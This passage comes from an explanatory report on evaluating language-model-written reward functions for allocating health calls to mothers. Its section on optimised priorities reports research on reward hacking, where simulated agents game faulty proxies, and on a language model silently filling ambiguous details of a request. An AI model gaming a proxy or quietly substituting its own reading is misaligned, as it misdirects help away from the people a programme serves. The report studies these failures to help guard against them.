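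The extreme budgets in the fifth step are an easy way to find programming errors. With no calls, or with a call for everyone every week, both objectives lead to the same allocation, so each group's engagement must be the same under both.

The objective needs a separate test at the real budget because published simulations assume much larger ones. ARMMAN can call about 0.5% of enrolled mothers in a week. The simulations in *Balancing Act* and in Kim and colleagues' work on fine-tuning assumed calls to 10%, and Xiong and Tambe's allowed up to 50%. A modest weight can bring in low-income women from well down the ranking when 10% of women get a call, but the same weight may change hardly any calls when only the top 0.5% do.

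For the last step, staff should first run the original wording several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same request. If the resulting lists of women usually overlap by 90%, but a new wording brings the overlap down to 60%, the wording matters. When Kim and colleagues asked to prioritise "midday calls", a model trained with ordinary DPO favoured women with call slots from 10:30 to 3:00, while the DPO-PRO model favoured only those with slots from 12:30 to 3:00. Staff could remove this ambiguity by stating the hours in the request. They should also test requests in the languages they use at work, because Behari and colleagues tested only English and list this as a limitation.

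### Where the simulated behaviour comes from

For each woman, the simulator stores the same four probabilities that SAHELI uses to rank her. Every simulated week, it looks up her chance of engaging, given her current state and whether she gets a call, and draws a random number to determine whether she engages. The simulation's results can therefore be only as accurate as those probabilities.

Records contain much more information about what women do without a call than about what they do after one. The data behind Behari and colleagues' simulator cover 7,668 mothers for seven weeks, and staff called only 20% of them, about 1,530 women. Any estimate of how the rest would respond to a call has to come from data on other women.

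Suppose the 1,530 women were spread evenly over 40 clusters, the number in Mate and colleagues' field study. Each cluster would have about 38 women with a call on record. If 40% of them engaged the week after, the true chance of engaging could easily be from 24% to 56%. If women in the cluster engage 10% of the time without a call, the benefit of calling is between 14 and 46 percentage points, a range wide enough to move the cluster from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

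In practice, software that selects women by their Whittle index keeps calling the same few kinds of women, so most of the call records are about them. A new priority usually directs calls to other women, whose responses are the least certain. Mate and colleagues found no usable call records for a few of their clusters and had to fill the gaps with a rule of thumb.

Even behaviour without calls is hard to predict for a newcomer. Mate and colleagues compared four ways of forming clusters. The three that started from registration details missed women's actual probabilities by about 0.22 on average, a large error for a number between 0 and 1. The method they chose groups women by their observed behaviour, and its error was only 0.027. But that figure apparently measures how close each woman is to the centre of her own cluster. A newcomer has no observed behaviour, so the software still has to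 predict her cluster from her registration details.

### Invented responses to calls

Verma and colleagues generated the artificial responses in *Balancing Act* by keeping each woman's estimated chance of engaging without a call and adding an effect. They drew the effect at random around a weighted sum of her age, income and education. In one dataset the weights were 0.8, −1.5 and 1. In the other two, either age or education had a weight of 10.

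Those last weights are hard to interpret. If each characteristic runs from 0 to 1, as in the paper's fully synthetic data, a call would raise the probability of engaging by an average of 4.75 for a woman halfway up every scale, but a probability can't rise by more than 1. The software must cap or rescale the result, but the published steps include neither. If it caps the probability at 1, a call in these two datasets makes most women certain to engage.

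Artificial responses are reasonable for comparing methods, since every method is tested on the same population, but ARMMAN can't use them to learn whether a particular reward function would help its low-income mothers. The researchers decided in advance that calls work better on low-income women.

The simulated programme also calls mothers more often than the real one did. It makes 210 calls a week for 12 weeks, or 2,520 calls to 2,100 mothers, so some mothers must get more than one. In the real programme, a mother got at most one. Mate and colleagues handled ARMMAN's minimum gap between calls by adding "sleeping" states, in which a woman who has just had a call is unavailable for some weeks. A test for a real programme would need a similar rule.

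### An error that reverses the ranking

Suppose a language model writes two reward functions for the request "prioritise low-income mothers". Function X gives 2 points for any engaged low-income mother and 1 for anyone else. Function Y gives 2 points only for low-income mothers who share a phone and 1 for anyone else. There are 60 calls, each group has at least 60 women, and only next week counts. The figures are invented.

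| Mothers | Assumed rise in chance of engaging | Points gained per call under X | Points gained per call under Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, own phone | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Low income, shared phone | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Not low income | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

X sends all 60 calls to low-income mothers with their own phone, and the simulator predicts that 18 more of them will engage. Y sends the calls to low-income mothers who share a phone, and the predicted gain is 12. X therefore looks like the better way to help low-income mothers.

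Suppose a call to a low-income mother with her own phone raises her chance of engaging by only 0.15, half the assumed figure. X still calls the same women, because the software still uses the estimate of 0.30, but only 9 more engage. Y's gain is still 12, so Y was the better choice. The ranking reverses whenever the true rise is below 0.20. If the estimate of 0.30 came from ten past calls, an error of 0.15 would be ordinary.

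More simulation won't reveal this mistake, because the simulator predicts what happens using the same 0.30 that the software uses to choose whom to call. Simulated gains are also usually too high, because optimisation picks the groups with the highest estimates, and some of those estimates are high only by luck.

One partial remedy is to split the records in half at random, plan the calls with probabilities estimated from one half, and score them with probabilities estimated from the other. A lucky estimate in the first half is unlikely to recur in the second. Another partial remedy is the fourth step of the procedure, where analysts can draw many sets of plausible responses, rerun both functions on each, and count how often X wins. If X wins in only 60% of them, the analysts still don't know which function is better.

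Analysts can also test an allocation rule without a simulator. Verma and colleagues' review of the SAHELI project describes off-policy evaluation, which uses records collected under one rule to estimate what another would have achieved. The estimate relies on weeks in which the old rule happened to make the choice the new one would have made. If the old rule hardly ever called low-income women who share a phone, the records provide almost no evidence about the effect of calling them.

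Better data would help all of these methods. If ARMMAN chose 50 of its 1,000 weekly calls at random, it would have 2,600 random calls after a year, or about 65 for each of 40 clusters if the clusters were the same size. But 5% of its calls would then go to women who may benefit less. The comparison group in the 2021 field study, whom staff called in order of enrolment, already provides some such data.

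### Who decides what the request meant

Even with a perfect simulator, researchers need a way to score the results, and their scores all depend on somebody's reading of the request.

| Study | Score | Whose reading it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Behari and colleagues | Points under a reference reward | The researchers' |
| Verma and colleagues, *Balancing Act* | Change in engagement among women in the most extreme category | The researchers' |
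| Kim and colleagues | Points under the 2024 reference rewards, and how often a judge prefers the result | The 2024 researchers' and GPT-4o mini's |
| Trabelsi | Match between the sites chosen and written advice | Gemini 2.5 Pro's |

Behari and colleagues worked with ARMMAN to choose requests close to what its health experts want, but they chose the age bands and weights in the reference rewards themselves. Each reference has the same form as the functions the language model writes, so a model can match it exactly, but officials' priorities may not fit that form.

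Kim and colleagues later used the same reference rewards and called them "ground-truth". These rewards are a useful common standard, but reusing them doesn't make them a better match for what ARMMAN's staff would say.

One advantage of reading "high" and "low" as the most extreme categories is that anyone can check this interpretation. Verma and colleagues also deliberately did not evaluate their system with the scores it uses to choose a reward function, because those scores would have favoured it over the older methods.

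The Ethiopian experiment has the least independent score. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the advice and the scoring function, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same company, tried to follow the advice. Good results show that Flash can satisfy Pro's interpretation of advice that Pro wrote. The scoring function also uses only the number of sites in each district. Trabelsi gives accessible terrain as an example of what experts know, but an expert's warning that people can't cross a certain river would affect the score only if it changed a district's total.

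A language-model judge can at least assess the whole result. In Kim and colleagues' study, though, the judge, GPT-4o mini, had also labelled the training data. Without added noise, the rank correlation between the judge's win rates and the reference rewards across the six fine-tuned models was only 0.2 (1 would be perfect agreement), and the model that came third on the reference rewards came last with the judge. With added noise, the correlation was 0.94.

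These scores can show that a system finds the right columns in the data, that it beats the default reward under a stated interpretation of the request, and that one method follows that interpretation better than another, but not that the interpretation is right. Two language models may agree because both interpreted the request correctly, or because both tend to take "low-income" to mean the bottom bracket.

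### Asking the people who make the requests

The people who write the requests can judge the results directly. ARMMAN's staff would write requests in their own words. For each request, researchers would produce several allocations for the same simulated population, using the default reward, a model-written reward, a programmer's reward and a reward based on a deliberately different reading of the request. The staff member who wrote the request and two colleagues would then separately compare unlabeled pairs of results and say which fits the request better.

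The colleagues' answers show how much agreement is possible. If a colleague agrees with the author on 75% of pairs, a language-model judge that agrees on 73% is about as good as a colleague, and one that agrees on 55% is barely better than chance. If the colleagues agree with the author only half the time, the request is too vague to use as a test, and the staff should rewrite it.

The same answers would show whether the existing scores are worth using. If staff choose an allocation that scores 0.9 over one that scores 0.7 no more than half the time, the difference in score has little practical meaning. The test doesn't have to be large. If staff chose the model-written reward over the default in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, that would be about two standard errors better than chance. Several answers from one person count for less than the same number from different people, because they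 aren't independent.

Officials can also look at a result that follows their request and realise that they asked for the wrong thing, a mistake that no fixed score can detect. In the lung exercise, one participant's comment about longer-term outcomes helped to change the measure.

### Field trials of the calls

The field evidence so far concerns the default reward. In an early pilot, Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021) predicted which women might stop engaging and used those predictions to choose whom to help. Their paper, *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, reports that engagement measures rose by 61.37%.

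Mate and colleagues then ran a larger randomised study of 23,003 women who had enrolled in February and March 2021. It lasted seven weeks from 26 April. All the women received the automated messages and could ask for a call by ringing ARMMAN and hanging up. One of the three groups got nothing more. In each of the other two, ARMMAN's staff also called an average of 225 women a week, chosen by the software in one group and in order of enrolment in the other. The staff didn't know which group a woman was in. By the end, they had called about 20% of the women in each of those two groups.

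Engagement usually declines over time, so the researchers counted "engagement drops". For each week, they subtracted the number of women engaged that week from the number engaged at the start, then added up the differences.

| | No added calls | Calls in order of enrolment | Calls chosen by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7,667 | 7,668 | 7,668 |
| Engagement drops over seven weeks | 1,944 | 1,843 | 1,322 |
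| Reduction compared with no added calls | – | 5.2% | 32.0% |
| p-value | – | 0.740 | 0.044 |

A p-value of 0.044 means that a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the calls had no effect. The software's group had 28.3% fewer drops than the group called in order of enrolment, with a p-value of 0.098. The researchers count this as significant at a 10% threshold, but most medical trials use 5%. The study is therefore better evidence that well-chosen calls help than that the software chooses better than calling in order of enrolment.

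The 32% is a share of the decline in engagement, so the absolute difference is smaller than the figure suggests. A little under half of the women were engaged at the start. Over the seven weeks, engagement averaged 3.6 percentage points below the starting level without added calls and 2.5 points below it with calls chosen by the software. Each call chosen by the software added about 0.4 engaged weeks during the study, compared with less than 0.1 for each call made in order of enrolment.

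A later trial compared two ways of training the software. Verma and colleagues report that it had 9,000 women in three equal groups, with 300 calls a week for six weeks in each of the two groups that got calls. The group without calls had 1,765 engagement drops. Software trained to predict women's behaviour accurately prevented 181 of them, or 10%. Software trained to maximise the resulting listening prevented 560, or 31%. (The text describes 560 as the lead over the other group, but 31% only fits if it is the total.)

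The first of these results is a reason not to rely on a single trial. Predicting behaviour and then ranking women by Whittle index prevented 32% of drops in 2021, but the same general approach prevented only 10% in this trial, even though women were more than three times as likely to get a call in any week. The prediction models and the women differed between the trials, and chance may have contributed. The result also shows why accuracy is a poor final test, since the software trained for accuracy did much less good.

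SAHELI's years of routine use show that the system works at scale, but not how much the calls achieved, because routine use has no randomised comparison group.

### From listening to health

More listening is useful only if it changes what women do. Verma and colleagues describe the design of a later study, which covered 34,453 women in several cohorts and looked at whether they took iron, folic acid and calcium supplements after the birth. Within each cohort, the researchers randomly assigned women to treatment or control groups. The software selected women in both groups, but staff called only the selected women in the treatment group, who made up about 35% of that group.

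Three months after the due date, interviewers surveyed the women by phone. The researchers compared the women who got a call with women in the control group whom the software had also selected. This is much fairer than comparing women who got calls with women who didn't, because the software picks women who are predicted to respond. It also avoids diluting the effect with the 65% whom nobody called.

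Verma and colleagues report statistically significant improvements in key health behaviours, and *Beyond Listenership* (2025) also attributes such improvements to the AI-selected calls. These results are the best support so far for using engagement as a proxy. However, the behaviours are self-reported, and women who have heard more messages about supplements may be more likely to say they take them.

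The comparison also covers only women selected under the default reward. A reward that favors low-income mothers would select different women, and an extra week of listening may help less if a woman can't afford the supplements, or more if she has no other source of advice. Before using engagement to measure progress on a new priority, ARMMAN could check whether the effect on supplement use differs by income among the women already surveyed.

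### A field test of a new reward function

None of the papers described above reports a field test of a model-written reward. Behari and colleagues say that ARMMAN did not deploy their method and that any real use would first need comprehensive field testing and ethical approval. Verma and colleagues say that *Balancing Act* involved no deployment. Kim and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation, as did Xiong and Tambe.

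A field test could randomly assign women to the default reward or the new one, with the same number of calls in each group. Researchers would then compare results between the two groups for low-income mothers, for everyone else, and for all women together. By adding a third group without added calls, researchers would measure how much the calls achieve for each income group, a number the simulators lack.

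Such a trial would need to be large. The 2021 study had 7,668 women in each group and only just detected the effect of the software's calls. If a quarter of the women have low incomes, a comparison limited to them has twice the margin of error, so detecting an effect of the same size would take about 31,000 women in each group. Concentrating calls on low-income mothers should increase the effect on them and reduce the number needed. But some low-income mothers would also get calls under the default reward, so the difference between the two groups would be smaller than the difference between calls and no calls. With 200,000 mothers enrolled at a time, ARMMAN's programme was big enough for a trial of this size.

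## How a stated priority goes wrong once it is optimised

An objective can pass its tests and still send help to the wrong people once a programme relies on it. It may leave out something that people value. Its proxy may stop matching the goal when software optimises it heavily, or people may change their behaviour in response to the rule. A language model may also have filled in a detail of the request without this being reported. The reported score looks good in every case, so staff need other evidence to identify the problem.

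### Something valued was left out

Software that maximises an objective will give up any amount of something the objective ignores for the smallest gain in something it counts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how far this can go. In the model, people value several things, always prefer more of each, and have limited resources to produce them, but the objective includes only some of them.

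They prove that if the software settles on a final result, everything the objective omits ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted thing were still above its minimum, the software could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise the objective, so the result wouldn't have been final.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The owners care equally about advertising revenue, good engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The objective counts only revenue and engagement. The amounts below are invented, and none can be negative.

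| | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The total rises at first because a small loss of variety and well-being brings large gains in revenue and engagement. It then falls below its starting level. Owners who evaluated the system during the rise would have concluded that the objective was working.

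Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the total can fall without limit. Roughly, trade-offs must get worse the further they go, and something omitted must be able to fall far enough. A phone programme has some protection against this. If the reward function leaves out graduates, they may lose all their live calls, but they still get the recorded messages, so their engagement can't fall much below what it would be without live calls. Other omitted things, such as women's willingness to answer calls from ARMMAN at all, could fall further.

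Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained software to tighten or relax social restrictions each day during a simulated epidemic in a population based on Austin, Texas. The objective counted health and economic costs but ignored political cost. Larger neural networks imposed restrictions before hospitals showed much sign of an outbreak. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but these networks did worse once the researchers counted the political cost of restrictions that the public could see no reason for. Whether this was a failure depends on how much political cost should matter, and the researchers had to decide that themselves.

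If the objective omits something important, it may sit at the lowest level the rules allow, such as a group with no calls or a district with exactly the minimum number of clinics. The obvious remedy is to limit what the software may reduce. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if the software must leave every omitted thing unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain.

When the budget is fixed, limiting one group's losses can also limit what low-income mothers gain, because another group usually has to lose calls before they can get more. In the 100-call example, suppose all the calls go to the other group at first. If managers let that group's gain of 25 engaged mothers fall by 10%, only ten calls can move, and those calls engage one more low-income mother. Someone also has to know what to protect. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object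 that constraints only shift the difficulty from writing a reward function to writing constraints. That seems slightly too harsh, because a manager can often say "no group may lose more than a tenth" without knowing how much one group's loss is worth in another group's gains.

### The proxy separates from the goal

Even an objective that covers everything people value depends on some way of measuring it. Goodhart's law is often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four ways this happens, as listed by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The examples here are invented.

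| Kind | What happens | Example in a phone programme |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains error, so the highest scores are partly luck | Software calls the women with the highest estimated response, and some of those estimates are too high |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal in the usual range but not at the extremes | Longer listening usually means more learning, but the longest times come from phones left playing in empty rooms |
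| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other | Women with evening slots learn more because they have more free time, so moving others to the evening doesn't help them learn |
| Adversarial | People manipulate the proxy | Health workers ask women to let every message play for 31 seconds |

Regressional error is the easiest to correct, because analysts can adjust high estimates towards the average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal error as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

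The harm a proxy's error does depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the proxy as the goal plus an error. If the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, someone who scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 1 point above average on the goal, so choosing high scorers still helps. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and choosing the very highest scorers does worse than choosing somewhat lower ones. ARMMAN calls about one woman in 200, so its software selects only from the top scores. Its proxy is fairly safe from very large errors because each woman counts as either engaged or not engaged in a week, whereas total minutes played would be riskier.

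Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally define two reward functions as "hackable" if they rank some pair of plans in opposite orders. Suppose a robot can clean three rooms that matter equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order of two plans, although it treats some unequal plans as equal. A reward for the attic alone ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms, so optimising it could make things worse.

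Skalse and colleagues prove that when software can choose any rule, including rules that act partly at random, a useful proxy avoids such reversals only if it ranks every rule exactly as the true reward does. Weights of 2 and 3 on low-income mothers are therefore hackable with respect to each other if they rank any two rules differently. Almost every reward function is hackable by this standard, so the label is little help in predicting how much harm to expect, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. The definition is more useful for a short list of options. If a system offers 20 candidate allocations, staff can rank a few of them and look for reversals in the software's ranking.

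### Nine faulty proxies

Pan and colleagues ran some of the first systematic experiments on how often optimising a faulty proxy does harm. They wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulations: traffic, an epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and a video game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each and scored the results with a separate true reward.

One traffic test used average speed as a proxy for the goal of short journeys. Smaller neural networks let a car join the motorway, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway moved faster, but the stopped car never reached its destination.

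The true reward fell as networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of these behaviour also changed suddenly. Wrong weights on the right quantities did harm in one case out of four, while using the wrong quantity, or measuring it over too small an area, did harm in four out of five. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a programme should check what it measures before spending much time on the weights.

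In most of the tests, the proxy and the true reward stayed positively correlated even as the harm occurred. A correlation in past records is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad behaviour automatically by comparing each network's actions with those of a trusted network. Guessing would score 50%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

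The insulin test shows how much these results depend on who defines the goal. Pan and colleagues took the patient's costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, so a network that gave more insulin and lowered the risk counted as misaligned. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same kind of simulation, but with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritised cost, so a network that failed in the first study might have done well in the second.

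Allocation software can surprise people in fewer ways than a network that drives cars, because it can only choose who gets the resource. Its allocations can still change suddenly, as when every call moved between groups at a weight of 2.5. Staff can recognise a failing proxy when it keeps improving while a separate measure of the goal stalls or falls. They have to take that measure among the people the new rule selects, because the proxy may still work well for everyone else.

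### Staying close to the existing rule

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that people choose a proxy because it matches the goal in the situations they are used to. For example, higher average speed means shorter journeys when people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under an existing rule, and say that reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than that rule did.

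Their remedy is to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the existing rule. The penalty compares how often the two rules lead to each combination of situation and action, rather than comparing only their actions. In the insulin simulation, each slightly smaller dose looks harmless, but together they lead to dangerous glucose levels. Penalties based only on actions failed to improve on the existing rule in the insulin and epidemic tests.

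The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where closer to zero is better.

| Simulation | Existing rule | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy alone was far worse than keeping the existing rule in all three tests. With a penalty for departing from the existing rule, the software achieved 84% of the possible improvement in the traffic test and 86% in the insulin test, but only 11% in the epidemic test. The existing rule in the epidemic test imitated real governments' responses, and the best rule was probably too different from those responses for software that had to stay close to them. The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty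 using the true reward, which a real programme couldn't observe, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

The method comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the existing rule, and let g be the proxy's gain in standard deviations. Let D be the distance between the rules (the square root of the chi-squared divergence), which is 0 for identical rules and grows quickly when the new rule often does things that the old one rarely did. The gain in the true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

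[g − D√(1 − r²)] / r

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the software against the worst true reward that the correlation allows. Their guarantee is

rg − √(1 − r²) × √(D² − g²)

Suppose 20% of calls go to low-income mothers, and a new rule raises this to 30% without changing which women it picks within each income group. The proxy gives one point for each call to a low-income mother, and its correlation with the true value of a call is 0.8. The proxy's average rises by 0.10 and its standard deviation is 0.40, so g is 0.25. D is also 0.25, because only income has changed. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees a true gain of 0.125 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues' formula guarantees 0.20, which is the exact gain here. If the new rule also picks different women within each group, D grows but g doesn't.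 Once D reaches 0.50, neither formula guarantees any gain.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method across five simulations. When the reward is a weighted sum of known characteristics, a version of their method also shows which weights would do the most damage. Staff could then judge whether anyone might really hold those priorities.

Both guarantees need a value for r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward, though staff could estimate it by rating a sample of past calls. The guarantees also apply only if the new rule does nothing that the old one never did. This is a serious gap because a new priority may be meant to reach women the old rule never called. Staying close to the old rule also preserves its faults as well as its merits. For example, a hospital that stayed close to enrolment based on predicted cost would have kept much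 of that rule's bias against Black patients.

### People respond to the rule

The simulations described earlier assume that the allocation rule does not affect people's recorded characteristics. In practice, once a characteristic earns priority, people have a reason to acquire it or to record it for someone else.

American heart transplantation changed in this way after October 2018, when OPTN replaced its three broad classes of adult candidates with six. Most candidates had been in the most urgent class. According to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, that class mixed patients of very different urgency, and doctors increasingly had to request exceptions for patients who didn't fit the standard criteria. The new system relies heavily on the type of device supporting the patient. It gave high priority to patients on temporary support, such as ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside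 the body, or a balloon pump in the main artery. It lowered the priority of stable patients with long-lasting implanted pumps, who can live at home.

Hospitals changed their treatment to match the new policy. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* cites several research groups that found a significant nationwide fall in implanted pumps among waiting patients and growing use of ECMO and balloon pumps.

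One explanation is gaming. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* examined patients with stiff or thickened heart muscle or a heart defect from birth. Most joined the list at the fourth level of urgency but tended to be at the second by transplant. They seem to have moved up by receiving balloon pumps rather than through the exceptions designed for them. This happened despite earlier concerns that the devices that earn priority don't generally help such patients. Balloon pumps are also the easiest route to higher priority. *Special Considerations for Advanced Heart Failure Surgeries* describes them as cheap and easy to insert, with a flow of 0.5 litres a minute compared with up to 10 for ECMO.

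The other explanation is better care. The revision was meant to get hearts to the sickest patients sooner, and *Use of mechanical circulatory support and survival* cites evidence that patients on temporary support now get transplants faster, with no increase in early deaths. Doctors may have become more willing to use temporary support when a heart is likely to arrive soon.

Survival figures are inconclusive. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* compares two periods, apparently before and after the change.

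| Alive 1,000 days after transplant | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| On ECMO at transplant | 71.1% | 81.0% |
| Not on ECMO | 86.3% | 83.9% |

The improvement for ECMO patients may reflect better treatment or shorter waits. It would also appear if hospitals had started putting healthier patients on ECMO to game the rule. A better test would compare how ill patients in each period were just before they received a device. If the later patients were less ill, the rule had changed who got the device.

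It may also be unfair to call an individual doctor's choice "gaming". If a balloon pump gets a patient a heart months earlier, inserting one may be the best available care for that patient, even if the heart would have done more good for someone else. In that case, the fault is in the rule, which gives patients priority for receiving a treatment.

A programme can look for this problem by comparing recorded characteristics before and after it announces a priority. If ARMMAN gave extra weight to incomes below 5,000 and the number of new mothers recorded just below that line doubled, some of the increase would probably come from changes in how people report income. The main remedy is to base priority on a condition that is hard to change and to ask for evidence of it. The heart revision did some of this by setting standard definitions of dangerous conditions such as cardiogenic shock, in which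 the heart can't pump enough blood. But asking for evidence can exclude people, and a poor mother may find it harder to prove her income than a richer one would.

### The language model fills a gap

When a language model writes the objective, the error can occur before any optimisation. The request leaves something open, such as the cutoff for "low-income" or the weight of a "slight" preference, and the model picks an answer without noting that others were possible. In the 2024 request about "technical challenges", for example, the model wrote functions that rewarded women for their age.

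When a request is misread, the function contains the wrong group or weight before any software runs, so reading it is enough to find the error. Average speed, by contrast, looked like a reasonable proxy until a network maximised it. Staying close to the old rule or limiting losses can reduce the damage from a misread request, but the function will still favour the wrong people.

Optimisation can make a small misreading much worse. Suppose a model uses illiteracy as a substitute for low income. Among 1,000 mothers, 300 can't read, and 200 of those have low incomes, so two-thirds of the favoured group are women the policy is meant to help. As in the 100-call example, calls work better on mothers who don't have low incomes. If the weight on illiteracy is large, the software gives all 100 calls to the mothers who can't read and respond best. These are the 100 who don't have low incomes, so no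 low-income mother gets a call.

Code that uses a characteristic the request never mentioned is a sign that the model made a choice the request didn't settle. So are repeated runs that favour different women. A programme could also have the model list every such choice, with the alternatives it rejected, but the list helps only with the choices that the model identifies.

### Treating the objective as evidence

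Staff can catch some of these errors by treating the written objective as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself. The 2017 paper *Inverse Reward Design* applies this idea to software. The software works out which true goals would have led a sensible designer to write this reward function for the situations the designer had in mind. It can act when those goals support the same action, but should be cautious otherwise.

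Suppose ARMMAN's managers choose a weight of 2 for low-income mothers after a pilot in one district. The women there are so closely matched that any weight above 1.1 gives the same list of calls. The managers' approval of that list therefore shows that they want a weight above 1.1, but not that they prefer 2 to 3. In the next district, the choice is between mothers A and B. A ranks first if the weight is below about 2.4, and B ranks first if it is above. Software that takes the weight of 2 literally calls A, whereas software that treats it as evidence of what the managers want finds that the pilot doesn't settle the choice, and asks them.

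The method covers only the goals someone thought to include, so it will miss the importance of women's trust if no candidate goal mentions trust. It also assumes that the reward function worked well where its designer tested it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) that this assumption fails in Pan and colleagues' simulations, where the faulty rewards lead to very poor results.

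Their alternative is to repair the reward function using people's judgements. The software optimises the current reward, and people then compare one of its results with one from an existing rule and say which is better. The software learns a correction from their answers, adds it to the original reward, and repeats the process. When the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the worse result's score over raising the better one's, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that score bad behaviour too highly.

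After two rounds, this method did much better than every other method tested in three of the four simulations, and it matched the best of them in the traffic simulation. The existing rule doesn't have to be good, because it serves only for comparison, and the method still matched or beat the others when that rule was random. But the "people" in these tests were software that answered from the true reward, with some random error. Real staff would have to compare weeks of results for thousands of women and might disagree with one another. In the insulin simulation, optimising the repaired reward for long enough made results worse again.

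The manager's beliefs about the software can also be wrong. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces some faulty rewards to people's mistaken ideas about what a system will do, and uses the mistakes they might be making to choose better questions to ask them. For example, a manager who sets a weight of 2 may expect low-income mothers to get about twice as many calls, when in fact they would get none. Asking "At this weight, none of the calls go to low-income mothers. Is that what you want?" would reveal the misunderstanding, while asking "Is 2 the right weight?" would only confirm the number.

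### Written objectives and unrecorded judgement

The main reason to use a written objective despite these failures, rather than leave the choice to experienced staff, is that people can find and correct its faults more easily than faults in judgements that nobody records. Researchers could show that the hospital software's target was wrong, swap it for another, and measure the difference. OPTN changed the lung score's blood-type points less than seven months after launch. If thousands of doctors had each been slightly unfair to patients with type O blood, the problem would have been hard to show, and OPTN would have had no formula to change.

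This is a good argument, but it depends on having records of something other than the objective. The hospital researchers needed diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs. A programme that records only its proxy could pursue a bad objective for years with excellent scores. A bad weight in a written rule also affects all 1,000 calls a week, whereas one health worker's poor judgement affects only the women on her list. And a published rule is easier to game than a judgement nobody can predict.

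Staff judgement can also be made easier to correct. Health workers who may replace some names on the weekly list can note each change and the reason for it. A hundred notes about women just above the income line would be good evidence that the line is in the wrong place.

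## Approving the objective and changing it after launch

A written objective is easier to correct than unrecorded judgement, but only if somebody has the authority to correct it and knows what it was supposed to achieve. Assigning that authority and recording the objective's purpose are easiest before launch.

### Who decides what

The official responsible for the policy goal makes the value judgements, deciding whom to favour, what counts as a benefit and how much other groups may lose. She doesn't have to read code, but she must see simulated results before approving anything.

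The analyst estimates the numbers and checks that the function matches the official's reading of the goal. Some technical choices are also value judgements, and an analyst who notices one should take it to the official. *Behind the Paper* describes such a choice in a system for distributing medicines in Sierra Leone. The team predicted demand by pooling data across health facilities and products, so that patterns from regions with good records could improve predictions for regions with poor ones. This raised a concern about equity, because poor records often come from the regions with the fewest resources.

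Researchers working with ARMMAN tried to avoid writing reward functions by hand. They report in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) that they found no clear way to hand-write rewards for all of the health experts' goals, and that hand-written rewards could be even more unfair. Their software learns the reward function from goals that experts state in aggregate, but an analyst would still have to check the learned function.

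A field worker may know things that aren't in the records, but she sees only the women on her own list. Her requests are therefore useful evidence for the official, but a poor basis for changing the calls in every district.

The people affected are the hardest to include, and professionals often speak for them. Buhr, Huynh and colleagues, in *Health Professional vs Layperson Values and Preferences on Scarce Resource Allocation*, surveyed 1,545 adults during the COVID-19 pandemic, 30% of them healthcare providers. Both groups generally agreed that scarce resources should go where they save the most lives. Professionals and the public may still disagree about how much weight to give each criterion. In the lung exercise, the public gave survival after a transplant more weight than urgency, while hospital professionals did the opposite. A programme like ARMMAN's should therefore consult some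 mothers, including those who would lose calls, before fixing a weight.

### When health workers disagree

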